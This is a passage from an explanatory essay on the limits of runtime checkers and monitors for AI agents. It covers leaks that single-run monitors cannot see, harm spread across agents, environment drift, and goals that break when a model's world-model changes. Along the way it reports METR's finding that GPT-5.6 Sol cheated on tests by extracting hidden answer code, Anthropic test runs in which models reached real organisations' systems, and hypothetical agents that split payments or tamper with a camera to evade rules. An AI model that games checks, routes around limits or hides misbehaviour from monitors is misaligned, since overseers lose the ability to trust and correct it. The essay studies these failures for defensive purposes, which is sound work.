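A longer memory cannot help with rules that compare what the assistant did with what it would have done in other circumstances. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free, but must not let the reasons she is busy affect its offers. When a busy block is an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers a colleague slot 10, but when the block is a confidential interview and the same slots are free, it offers slot 11. Both offers are accurate and neither mentions the interview, but the choice of slot depends on why the user is busy, so a colleague who knew the assistant's habits could learn something from it.

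An ordinary rule on traces permits or forbids each run separately. A *hyperproperty* is a rule about the whole set of runs a system can produce. It is a *2-safety property* if any violation can be proved with two finite runs, because no system that obeys the rule can produce both.

For the calendar, let req(t) be the request in run t, cal(t) the full calendar and out(t) the reply. Let D pick out the information the assistant may use, in this case which slots are free. Let α pick out the parts of the reply that matter, such as the slots it offers. A set of runs S obeys the rule if, for every t and t′ in S,

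req(t) = req(t′) and D(cal(t)) = D(cal(t′)) together imply α(out(t)) = α(out(t′)).

The runs that offer slots 10 and 11 have the same request and the same free slots but different offers, so no assistant that can produce both obeys the rule. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor of single runs can't detect any such violation without raising false alarms:

1. Take any run t, and imagine an assistant that can produce only t.
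2. To test this assistant, compare t with every run it can produce. The only comparison is between t and itself, and the offers are identical, so the assistant obeys the rule.
3. A monitor that reads only t cannot tell whether it came from this obedient assistant or from one that leaks. If it raises an alarm on t, it raises a false alarm on the obedient assistant.
4. A monitor with no false alarms therefore never raises an alarm on t. Since t could be any run, it never raises an alarm at all and detects no violation.

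The proof applies however intelligent the monitor is, but it allows for some strange assistants. A run whose reply says "she has an interview on Tuesday" also passes, because some assistant might write that sentence whatever the calendar contained. A sensible monitor would flag the reply, and an ordinary rule about private data could forbid it. The theorem matters more when the assistant offers slot 11, because that reply contains no sign of why it chose the slot.

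*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that a single run can provide statistical evidence of a leak when leaks look different from ordinary replies. Its experiments involve a service that might give one customer another customer's data. If a customer asks for her delivery address and the reply is a blood type, a 20-line program can detect the error every time. Nine language models averaged only 60.9% accuracy on such cases, where guessing would give 50%. When the wrong customer's address looks just like the right one, no monitor that reads only one reply can do better than guessing.

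### What existing guardrails observe

Pandey and colleagues ranked monitors in levels, with each level observing everything the one below it does and something more. They assigned each of six published guardrails the highest level its design could support. They read the guardrails' designs but did not run them.

| What the level adds | What a monitor can newly detect | Guardrails at this level |
|---|---|---|
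| The current action | None of the eight types of violation | Per-tool approval |
| An estimate of the user's intent | Actions outside the task | Task Shield |
| Data labels and a purpose label | Labelled data used for the wrong purpose | None |
| A record of where data came from | Output from a forbidden source | RTBAS |
| Consent for each action | A single disclosure without consent | None |
| Delegated authority and its renewal | Use of authority that nobody has reconfirmed | CaMeL |
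| Running records of intent and consent | Disclosures that exceed consent in total | None |
| Transfers between domains | Labelled data reaching a forbidden output, with some false alarms | Fides, SAFEFLOW |
| A second run with the same purpose | Replies that depend on an unauthorised reason | None |

The order and number of the middle levels come from the paper's own classification. The last row follows from the theorem, and none of the six guardrails reaches it.

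Nine language models then judged the calendar runs one action at a time, in ten versions of the scenario with three repetitions each. Eight approved every action. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked at least one action in 3 of its 30 trials, and in 1 of 30 trials where the offers did not differ. The approvals were correct, since each run complies when taken alone. All nine models reliably blocked an openly improper action, forwarding data to an outsider. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged all 30 pairs and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17. The experiment mainly illustrates the theorem and shows that most of these models can make the comparison once they have both runs.

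Pandey and colleagues also looked for the leak in a working agent. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 80 scheduling tasks, changing only the hidden reason, and found no leak, which puts the rate in such tasks below 3.7% with 95% confidence. But they could test for the leak only because they controlled the calendar and could compare the runs afterwards.

### Limits of comparing runs

Deciding what D and α contain can take substantial human judgement, as the paper concedes. For example, a first analysis in its own audit appeared to show a consistent leak, but the program had counted a word that was phrased differently in the two conditions, while the slots offered were identical. Pandey and colleagues discarded the result because α was not meant to track wording. If wording really did vary with the hidden reason, a stricter user might want to count it as a leak.

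Most language-model agents also choose partly at random, so two runs can differ even when no secret caused the difference. Suppose an assistant offers slot 10 half the time when the busy block is a meeting and 60% of the time when it is an interview. A single pair of runs provides almost no evidence of this difference. With 100 runs in each condition, the expected difference of 10 percentage points is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. With 400 runs in each, it is nearly three times the standard error. Xu proves that the number of runs needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the size of the difference. If both conditions can produce the same replies, no finite number of runs can show with certainty whether the secret affects the replies.

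The second run also has to be carried out. When Xu told language models to imagine the second run and compare the results, they were 50.4% accurate, and the reply they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. With a real second run and a clear comparison rule, accuracy rose to 90%. For the email assistant, this means running a copy with an altered calendar and tools that don't actually send anything.

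It is also difficult to choose which parts of a reply to compare. Some replies in Xu's tests contained a second item that the customer hadn't requested. Comparing only the requested item caught 99.7% of leaks in that item but only 1.4% of leaks in the second one. Comparing the entire reply caught 90.4% of leaks in the second item, but it also flagged 75.7% of harmless traffic, because replies often varied for reasons unrelated to leaks.

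A designer can avoid the comparison by giving the part of the assistant that writes the offer only the list of free slots. The reasons then can't affect its choice, but the assistant also can't use them for legitimate purposes, such as leaving time to travel back from an appointment.

### Harm spread over several systems

Even a complete record of one assistant's runs may contain only part of a harm. Suppose the user's assistant tells the roofer which week her house will be empty, and a neighbour's assistant tells him where the spare key is. Each answer may be reasonable, and neither assistant's checker has access to both facts.

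Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured this kind of leak in 119 scenarios. In one, separate agents hold customers' names, their purchases and their insurance claims. By questioning each agent, an attacker can work out that a customer named John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for heart trouble. Agents that reasoned step by step about each question, without considering the questioner's aims, blocked as few as 31% to 39% of sensitive questions. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan, so the results are closer to a worst case than an ordinary attack.

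When the agents tried to infer what the questioner wanted, they blocked 89% to 97% of sensitive questions, but the success rate on harmless requests fell to between 53% and 62%. When they shared their question histories and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive questions, and the success rate on harmless requests was between 66% and 70%. However, a shared history gathers the fragments that the agents had kept apart into one place, and agents belonging to different companies may not have a shared history.

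This kind of harm can occur without an attacker. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents with separate objectives that could ask each other for favours. The agents often granted these favours using actions they were permitted to take, and so bypassed the workflow that should have governed those actions. Some favours caused avoidable harm to a team outside the exchange. Rules that confined agents to their own tasks worked better than rules that only redirected requests.

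*HARP* (2026) proposes measuring how far an attack spreads by dividing the total harm across all agents by the harm to the agents the attacker targeted. A ratio of 5 would mean that four fifths of the harm fell on other agents, so a monitor that watched only the targeted agents would miss most of it. The ratio doesn't measure total damage, since a small harm that doubles and a large one that doubles both score 2.

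### Harm after monitoring ends

The history continues after the checker stops reading and the trace ends. Suppose the assistant misunderstands its user and emails her landlord three months' notice on her flat. When the checker has to decide, she has lost nothing and may still notice the mistake in time. Whether she loses the flat depends on events that have not happened yet, so no observable can record the outcome, and the checker can at best predict it.

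Monitoring usually covers a much shorter period. The runtime guarantees that Dantas and colleagues found in their review apply only to single steps or short horizons, and SafetyDrift forecasts five steps ahead. A short test can also make a postponed violation look like a prevented one. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested a defence that reads a model's internal states to forecast unauthorised actions and steers the model away from them. On Gemma-4, intervening at one turn reduced the violation rate from 41% to 5.5%, but 70% of the initially prevented violations occurred within the next six turns, which would bring the rate back to about 30%. The paper therefore recommends screening every action and judging prevention over whole episodes.

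Screening every action works while the agent is still acting. In the lease example, the email was the assistant's only contribution. When the landlord finds a new tenant two months later, the assistant proposes no action, so the checker has nothing to block.

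## When the environment changes or the system adapts to the check

A checker's rule stays the same while the world around it changes. The people who wrote the rule had an argument for why it would prevent a harm, and the argument has the form

invariant + linking assumptions ⇒ no harm.

This argument applies only to histories in which all its assumptions are true. If one stops being true, the checker still reads the same observables and correctly reports that the invariant holds, so its log looks the same as before. Harm may or may not follow, but the argument no longer gives a reason to expect none.

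### Three changes around the assistant

Suppose the user's accountant is on the approved list, so the assistant may send her documents that contain private information. In March she changes jobs and sets her old address to forward all mail to the colleague who took over her clients, whom the user has never met. The privacy rule works only if nobody but the approved person reads mail sent to an approved address. The forwarding happens on the accountant's mail server after the assistant has sent the message, so an email sent in April leaves the same trace as one sent in February.

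A new tool can have the same effect. Suppose a developer adds `book_travel(trip, card)`, which charges the user's stored card. The payment cap relied on all money leaving through `transfer`, which was true until this release. A $2,000 booking with a fraudulent travel site now leaves every counter at zero. The company made this change itself and could have noticed the conflict, but a developer who works on travel may never have read the argument for the payment cap.

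A checker can also let through more harm when the mix of requests changes. In the invented records of 10,000 payments, a checker that blocked every new payee let through two harmful payments, both among the 82 over-the-cap payments to known payees. Suppose the company signs up small firms, which often pay large sums to regular suppliers, and over-the-cap payments to known payees rise to 820 in every 10,000. If the same share of these payments is harmful, the checker lets through about 20 harmful payments instead of two, although no kind of payment has become riskier.

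A change in how often different histories occur cannot by itself stop an invariant from covering a harm, because coverage depends only on which histories are possible. But it can make every measured error rate out of date, including those used in statistical guarantees that hold only if conditions stay the same.

### A range that held on Ariane 4

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine, then broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, one active and the other on standby. Both had the same hardware and software, and their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

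The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might overflow, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to limit the computer's workload and believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. The number related to horizontal velocity did stay in range on Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 horizontal velocity built up five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit.

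The units enforced the invariant that any unit detecting an exception must shut down and leave the work to the other. This relied on a second assumption, that exceptions come from random hardware faults, which are unlikely to hit both units at once. But both units ran the same software on the same flight. The standby unit stopped first and the active one about 0.05 seconds later, both as the rule required. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to an extreme position.

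The units had passed rigorous environmental tests, some of them harsher than Ariane 5 required, but nobody had tested them on Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' requirements. The calculation that failed had no use in flight. It aligned the unit before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a late hold in the countdown would not require a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but the engineers kept the feature so that the two rockets would have common software.

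### Memory isolation and the processor's hidden state

Processors let several programs share a computer while preventing each from reading data it isn't allowed to access. Engineers state this invariant over the *architectural state*, which is the registers, the memory and the program's current position. A processor also has a *microarchitectural state*, which includes caches of recently used data and records that help it guess what a program will do next. To save time, the processor acts on a guess before it knows whether the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, it restores the registers and continues as though it had never done the extra work.

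*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that the linking assumption was false, because work the processor discards can reveal secrets. The processor does not undo that work's changes to the cache, and a program can detect them by timing its own memory accesses. The researchers recovered secrets from another program's memory, and JavaScript code in a browser could read data from the browser's own process. The architectural state showed no forbidden access in either case.

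*Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem using a function that maps each microarchitectural state to the architectural state it implements. Many of these hidden states map to the same architectural state, just as many histories can produce the same reading. In the paper's model, a program can receive a 0 or a 1 and then "forget" it, so that both runs end in the same architectural state. The hidden states still differ, and a clock can be enough to tell them apart. A processor proved correct at the architectural level can therefore leak secrets, which undermines proofs about programming languages that rely on that correctness.

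The assumption had been false for years in billions of devices when researchers disclosed the attacks in January 2018. The disclosure didn't change the processors, but people now knew how to exploit the false assumption. Engineers had known about timing attacks since the 1990s, but those attacks revealed information about computations that a program actually performed, so developers could focus on hardening sensitive code such as encryption. The new attacks could expose data that no legitimate computation was using.

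Mcilroy and colleagues at Google found no complete software fix. Google's Chrome browser stopped relying on the programming language to keep secrets apart and put them in separate processes instead. But Kocher and colleagues list process separation among the mechanisms whose assumptions the attacks violate, so this defence also depends on how the hardware behaves. They want processor specifications to state what a processor may leak, which would give software developers a written assumption to work from.

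### An evaluation with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests that wrongly assumed the test machines had no internet access. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that supplied the test environments, and models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it applies to public models, which it says is safe only if the environment is contained.

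The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic did not find the open connection until it reviewed its records in late July. The statement in the prompt was the same whether the connection was open or closed, so it was no evidence of either. Outcomes were also a poor guide, because only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, were part of the incidents. Waiting for harm to reveal the broken assumption might have taken a long time, whereas trying to connect from the affected machine would probably have revealed it at once. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every access path beforehand and monitoring the logs during the runs would have helped it find the problem sooner.

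### Monitoring the assumptions

A developer can have the checker test an assumption instead of relying on it. For example, the checker could compare the assistant's current tools with the list that existed when someone last reviewed the payment cap, and refuse to run if they differ. It could count the payments with each reading every week and raise an alarm if the counts differ too much from the old ones. It could also send everyone on the approved list a monthly request to confirm their address.

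Developers can also declare an *operating domain*, the set of conditions under which they claim the safety argument holds. For the assistant, this might be personal accounts, two named tools and at most 20 payments a day. If a developer adds `book_travel`, the assistant is outside the domain, and the checker can block all payments until someone reviews the cap.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board similarly argued that a "declaration of limitation" should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. The specification of the rocket's measuring units did not mention the operating restrictions that resulted from their design, and the Board argued that a declaration would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. The Board also found that the source code did not directly mention the engineers' reasons for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the volume of documents hid those reasons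 from outside reviewers. It recommended identifying every implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies, and giving justification documents the same attention as code.

However, a monitor for an assumption also tests a condition on observables, so the safety argument now needs the further assumption that the original one is true whenever that condition holds. This new assumption can also fail. When the monthly request arrives at the accountant's old address, her colleague may click the link, and the monitor will then record the address as confirmed. The developer could require a phone call instead, but the colleague may also have taken over her number.

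This regress ends when someone accepts an assumption without monitoring it. A monitor is still worth adding if it detects most failures. Suppose one approved address in 100 starts forwarding its mail, and the monthly request detects nine in ten of these cases. Then only one address in 1,000 forwards mail unnoticed.

The benefit disappears if the same event defeats both the original assumption and the monitor. A thief who takes over the accountant's mailbox receives the private mail and can also answer the requests for confirmation. Ariane's standby unit likewise gave no protection, because the same number stopped both units.

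Developers must also decide what should happen when a monitor detects a problem. Ariane's software detected the overflow, but it was required to respond by shutting down, which destroyed the rocket. The Board recommended that sensors keep sending the best data they can. Blocking all payments is a reasonable response for the assistant on most days, but not on the day the home insurance premium is due.

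### Selection for passing the check

The system can also change, even if it represents the world as before. Training may reward an assistant for tasks that pass the check. Developers may keep whichever version triggers the fewest blocks, and an agent may respond to a block by trying something else. Each of these processes selects for behaviour that passes the check.

Suppose investigators find the word "urgent" in the stated purpose of 60 of the 100 harmful payments but only 50 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so the checker blocks any payment with that word. The company then trains the assistant to complete as many payments as possible. Versions that write "roof deposit" complete more payments than versions that write "urgent roof deposit", so training favours them. After a while the word almost never appears, and the harmful payments that used to contain it go through, even though nobody trained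 the assistant to help thieves and the thieves did nothing new.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when this kind of optimisation is bound to do damage. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and her utility U increases with each one. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with each attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot receives a *proxy*, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

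One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

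| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Utility rises at first, because revenue and engagement were low, and then falls below its starting value.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

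Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. For every level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Some attribute omitted from the proxy must also be able to fall low enough. Fully optimising any proxy that increases with its attributes then leaves utility no higher than u, however low u is. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy. Diminishing returns are enough for compactness, under some technical conditions. In the table, utility falls only from 16 to 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero.

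The theorem concerns objectives, but an invariant is usually a limit. The assistant gains nothing by staying further under the cap, so the cap alone creates no pressure of this kind. The theorem is more relevant if training rewards the assistant for completed payments per hour and ignores the time it spends asking the user whether an invoice looks right, because asking fewer questions then frees time for more payments. Even so, the theorem describes only the eventual result of full optimisation and does not predict when utility will start to fall.

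Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the damage. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current value, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But this requires people to stop the robot from affecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Alternatively, people can regularly replace the proxy with one based on the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees an improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. If the robot might waste resources, switching it off immediately is the best way to guard against the worst case.

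*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a slightly wrong proxy can also lead to very bad results. In its example, an agent receives a large reward M for reaching its final goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the proxy is exact except that it also gives M/20 for each step the agent spends at an intermediate goal, which is useful only as a means to the final one. If the wait lasts 1,000 steps, pursuing the final goal earns only about M/1,000 per step, so an agent that maximises the proxy stays at the intermediate goal forever.

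### The nearest plan that the rule allows

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a related problem. If developers add a penalty that excludes a system's preferred plan, the system's next-best plan may be the most similar one that avoids the penalty.

In the article's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give them heroin. The programmers respond with penalties, and each one blocks the plan that prompted it, but the AI then finds another. After they penalise giving heroin, it considers cocaine, and after they penalise every listed drug, it plans to invent a new one. Later it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then an advertising campaign to persuade people to take the drug voluntarily.

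The payment cap could lead to the same pattern. Suppose the user wants the roofer to have all 1,900 dollars by tonight, and the checker blocks a single transfer. If the roofer has four accounts, the assistant can send 475 dollars to each. If the developer then has the checker add up payments to accounts in the same name, the assistant can ask the roofer's supplier to bill the user for the materials. The assistant can find these workarounds just by looking for another way to complete the task, without any wish to evade the cap.

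According to the article, this problem can be expected when three conditions hold: the system chooses or searches for plans by their results, the domain contains too many similar plans to list, and the developers cannot completely specify what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because a programmer can examine every square. The calls to `transfer` alone are nearly as easy to analyse, but an assistant that can also send free text to anyone has far more options. The article concludes that developers should confine a system to approved kinds of plan rather than try to list the forbidden ones.

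A commenter named Paul replied that a system that maximises a goal minus a list of penalties looks doomed for many other reasons. He therefore saw the problem as an argument against building such systems, and expected reasonable developers to choose other designs. Yudkowsky suspected that those designs would also search for the best plan among many.

Their disagreement matters less for checkers, because an agent doesn't have to maximise anything to try a second route after a block. The agents in the earlier study of monitored transactions tried a second route when they were blocked.

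### Three estimates from one evaluation

Automatic tests of an AI model's ability can fail in a similar way. The observable is a passed test, but evaluators want to know whether the model can do the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

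METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

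| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as success gives a figure at least 24 times as high as the standard method's, and well beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks. The standard method may underestimate the model, since the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. It may also overestimate the model, because undetected cheating counts as success.

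The evaluation does not show why the model cheated. Training that rewards passing automatic tests could favour cheating, but METR believes that the prompts and task wording also affect how often it occurs.

METR published a further update in November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When models designed new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. These weaknesses would be expected if training mainly improves the abilities that automatic checks can score, although tasks that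 require judgement may also simply be harder.

METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. OpenAI had avoided training the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Such training would select for reasoning that looks harmless, making it less useful as evidence. METR said it could be more concerned if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection. It does not think ordinary tests before release can rule this out. OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

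### Blocking a cause or blocking a sign

An invariant withstands selection best if it blocks a *necessary cause* of the harm, an event that every harmful history contains. Such an invariant covers the harm, so selection cannot produce a harmful history that satisfies it. The payment cap does this for large same-day payments to one account through `transfer`. Blocking the word "urgent" is less robust because the word is only a sign of fraud, and a thief can receive the money just as easily without it.

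The same distinction applies to cheating on tests. A model can copy an answer from hidden source code only if it can read that code, so moving the code to a machine the model cannot reach removes a necessary cause of this cheating. A classifier that flags suspicious transcripts leaves the code within reach, and training the model to avoid being flagged may produce cheating that looks like ordinary work.

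Whether a cause is necessary depends on the linking assumptions. Until the developer added `book_travel`, the assistant had to call `transfer` to spend the user's money. Selection can also lead the system to an existing route that nobody had considered.

Many useful checks fall between these extremes. One example is a block on new payees, which works because a thief needs the money to reach an account he controls, and the user has usually never paid that account before. He can get around the block only by persuading the user to approve the first payment or by taking over an account she already pays. Both take more effort than leaving out a word, and both give someone a chance to notice the fraud.

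## When the system's model of the world changes

A system's *world-model*, or ontology, is the set of entities, variables and regularities it uses to represent and predict the world. The email assistant's world-model might contain accounts, payees and invoices. Developers may replace it when they train a new version, or the assistant may revise it as it learns. The world-model can change even if nothing outside the assistant does. How the change affects an invariant depends on where the invariant's terms get their meaning.

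### Three places to state a rule

The payment cap is defined using the arguments of the tool call. Suppose a new version of the assistant no longer represents payees and instead predicts how money moves through the banking system. It still has to call `transfer` with an account number and an amount, so the checker enforces the cap as before and its terms keep their meaning. The linking assumptions may become less secure, as with any more capable system, and the cap still can't refer to who owns the account.

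A developer could look for the missing fact inside the assistant. Suppose one internal variable is high whenever the payee is a stranger to the user, and the checker blocks a payment when that variable exceeds 0.8. After retraining, the same variable may track whether the payee is abroad, or nothing that anyone can describe. Every payment may still satisfy the rule, but the rule would no longer detect strangers. Even if the new model represents strangers better than the old one did, the checker can't use that representation until someone finds the variable that now tracks them.

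The checker could instead have a fixed model of its own, such as a table of people, the accounts they own and their relationship to the user. Retraining the assistant does not change what the entries mean. However, someone has to translate each proposed action into the table's terms, and a more detailed world-model may contain situations that the table cannot express. For example, if the table assumes that whoever owns an account also controls it, no rule written in its terms can single out accounts that one person owns and another controls.

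### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent's goals can lose their meaning in the same way. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function assigns a number to each state in its model of the world according to how desirable that state is. The programmers wrote the function for a model they understood. If the agent replaces that model, the function gives no value for any state of the new one, which de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*. For example, an agent may have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms.

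He works with *finite state models*, which have a limited number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. A matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old model is O₀ and the new one is O₁, and both use the same actions and readings.

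The method looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. It also looks for a map φ⁻¹ in the opposite direction, which need not be an exact inverse. The maps are good if each model can stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The method therefore minimises

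Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, summed over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first. (The paper's displayed formula has extra factors in the two terms with A, which make the matrices impossible to multiply, so the terms above follow the paper's explanation in words.) The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, written U∘φ.

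De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and observe only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. A simple search, repeated ten times from random starting points, found a map that matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and splits the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner positions. The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

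De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. He also considers defining goals entirely over sensor readings, since the set of possible readings does not change. He rejects this because the builders care about the environment, and a reading is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. An invariant over tool arguments also stays defined when the system's model changes, but the arguments are likewise only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

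### An invariant with no place for a new state

Suppose the assistant has to carry an invariant over from its old model of the world to a new one. In the old model, the account in the email belongs either to the roofer (state R) or to a thief (state T), and the invariant forbids paying the instalments in state T. After making a small test payment, the assistant can observe whether the bank confirms the roofer's name and whether the roofer complains that the money never arrived.

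The new model adds two states. In H, the account belongs to the roofer, but a thief has hijacked it. In F, the roofer has sold his invoices to a finance company, which legitimately collects the money in its own name.

| State | Name matches, no complaint | Name matches, complaint | Name differs, no complaint | Name differs, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: roofer's account | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
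| T: thief's account | 1% | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| H: hijacked account | 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| F: finance company | 1% | 1% | 97% | 1% |

This is a single decision with no movement between states, so only the term D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) is needed. R and T map to themselves with zero divergence, but H has no counterpart among the old states. Any mixture of R and T predicts a matching name with a complaint only 1% of the time, but in H this happens 97% of the time. The best mixture weights R and T equally and has a divergence of 6.29 bits, only slightly below the 6.34 bits for R or T alone.

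The translated invariant therefore counts H as half forbidden, and the same calculation gives F the same score and the same divergence. A checker that blocks at one half stops payments to both the thief and the finance company, and one that blocks only above one half allows both payments. Blocking every state with a large divergence doesn't separate them either. The new model distinguishes H from F easily, but the map back to the old model merges them, so the rule can't separate the harmful case from the harmless one.

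The forbidden share of H, one half, is also sensitive to the exact percentages. If 2% of hijacked accounts produced a matching name and no complaint, and 96% a matching name and a complaint, that share would fall to about a third, though the theft would be just as harmful. H belongs with T because the user loses her money in both, but φ compares only predictions, not losses.

### Objections, and different kinds of change

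One objection to de Blanc's method is that it loses detail. If the old model grades fraud risk from 0 to 9 and the new one from 0 to 99, a map that drops the last digit gives ten different risks the same value. A map that uses probabilities can smooth the steps, but the old function doesn't determine how the values in between should vary. The designer has to add a preference, such as that similar states should have similar values.

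Another objection is that the agent may not need to search for φ, because the evidence for a new model often supplies the translation. Relativity, for instance, came with rules relating its velocities to the older ones. Similarly, investigators who discover the first hijacked account will also learn that its victim lost money. They can then add H to the forbidden states directly, provided people are still examining such cases.

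Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that connecting old goals to a new model involves several problems. In a change of *granularity*, the new model describes the same environment in more or less detail, as when physicists replaced atoms with subatomic particles. The corridor is a simple example. Such changes can be easy or extremely hard to handle, depending on whether the old concept reduces neatly to new ones, whether many different arrangements can realise it, and whether the two models have enough in common to compare.

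When the *context* changes, the level of detail stays the same but the circumstances alter what a category means. Pärnpuu's example is a pointing finger, which may be neutral in one culture and very insulting in another. For the assistant, an address may be private in an email to a stranger and ordinary in an email to a courier. A more detailed description of the address would not distinguish the two cases, because the difference lies in the relationship between the people.

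Pärnpuu also discusses goals whose object turns out not to exist, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. An agent can never achieve such a goal, and it can never violate an invariant about a nonexistent object. If the rule caps payments to the roofer's bookkeeper and the roofer has no bookkeeper, every trace satisfies the rule, but the rule protects nobody.

Some researchers want to build systems that choose and change their own goals. Pärnpuu argues that even these systems must connect goals to actions as their models change. For an invariant, the problem arises whatever the system's goals are, because the people who wrote the rule want it to keep preventing the same harm.

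### The guarded vault

If a system's own model contains a fact that the checker lacks, the developers could train the system to report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine why this is difficult. The problem is often called ELK.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A part of the AI called the *predictor* takes the camera's recent video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a robber take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the invariant "the camera shows the diamond" would still hold.

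The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the video correctly in such a case. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer and hope it will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

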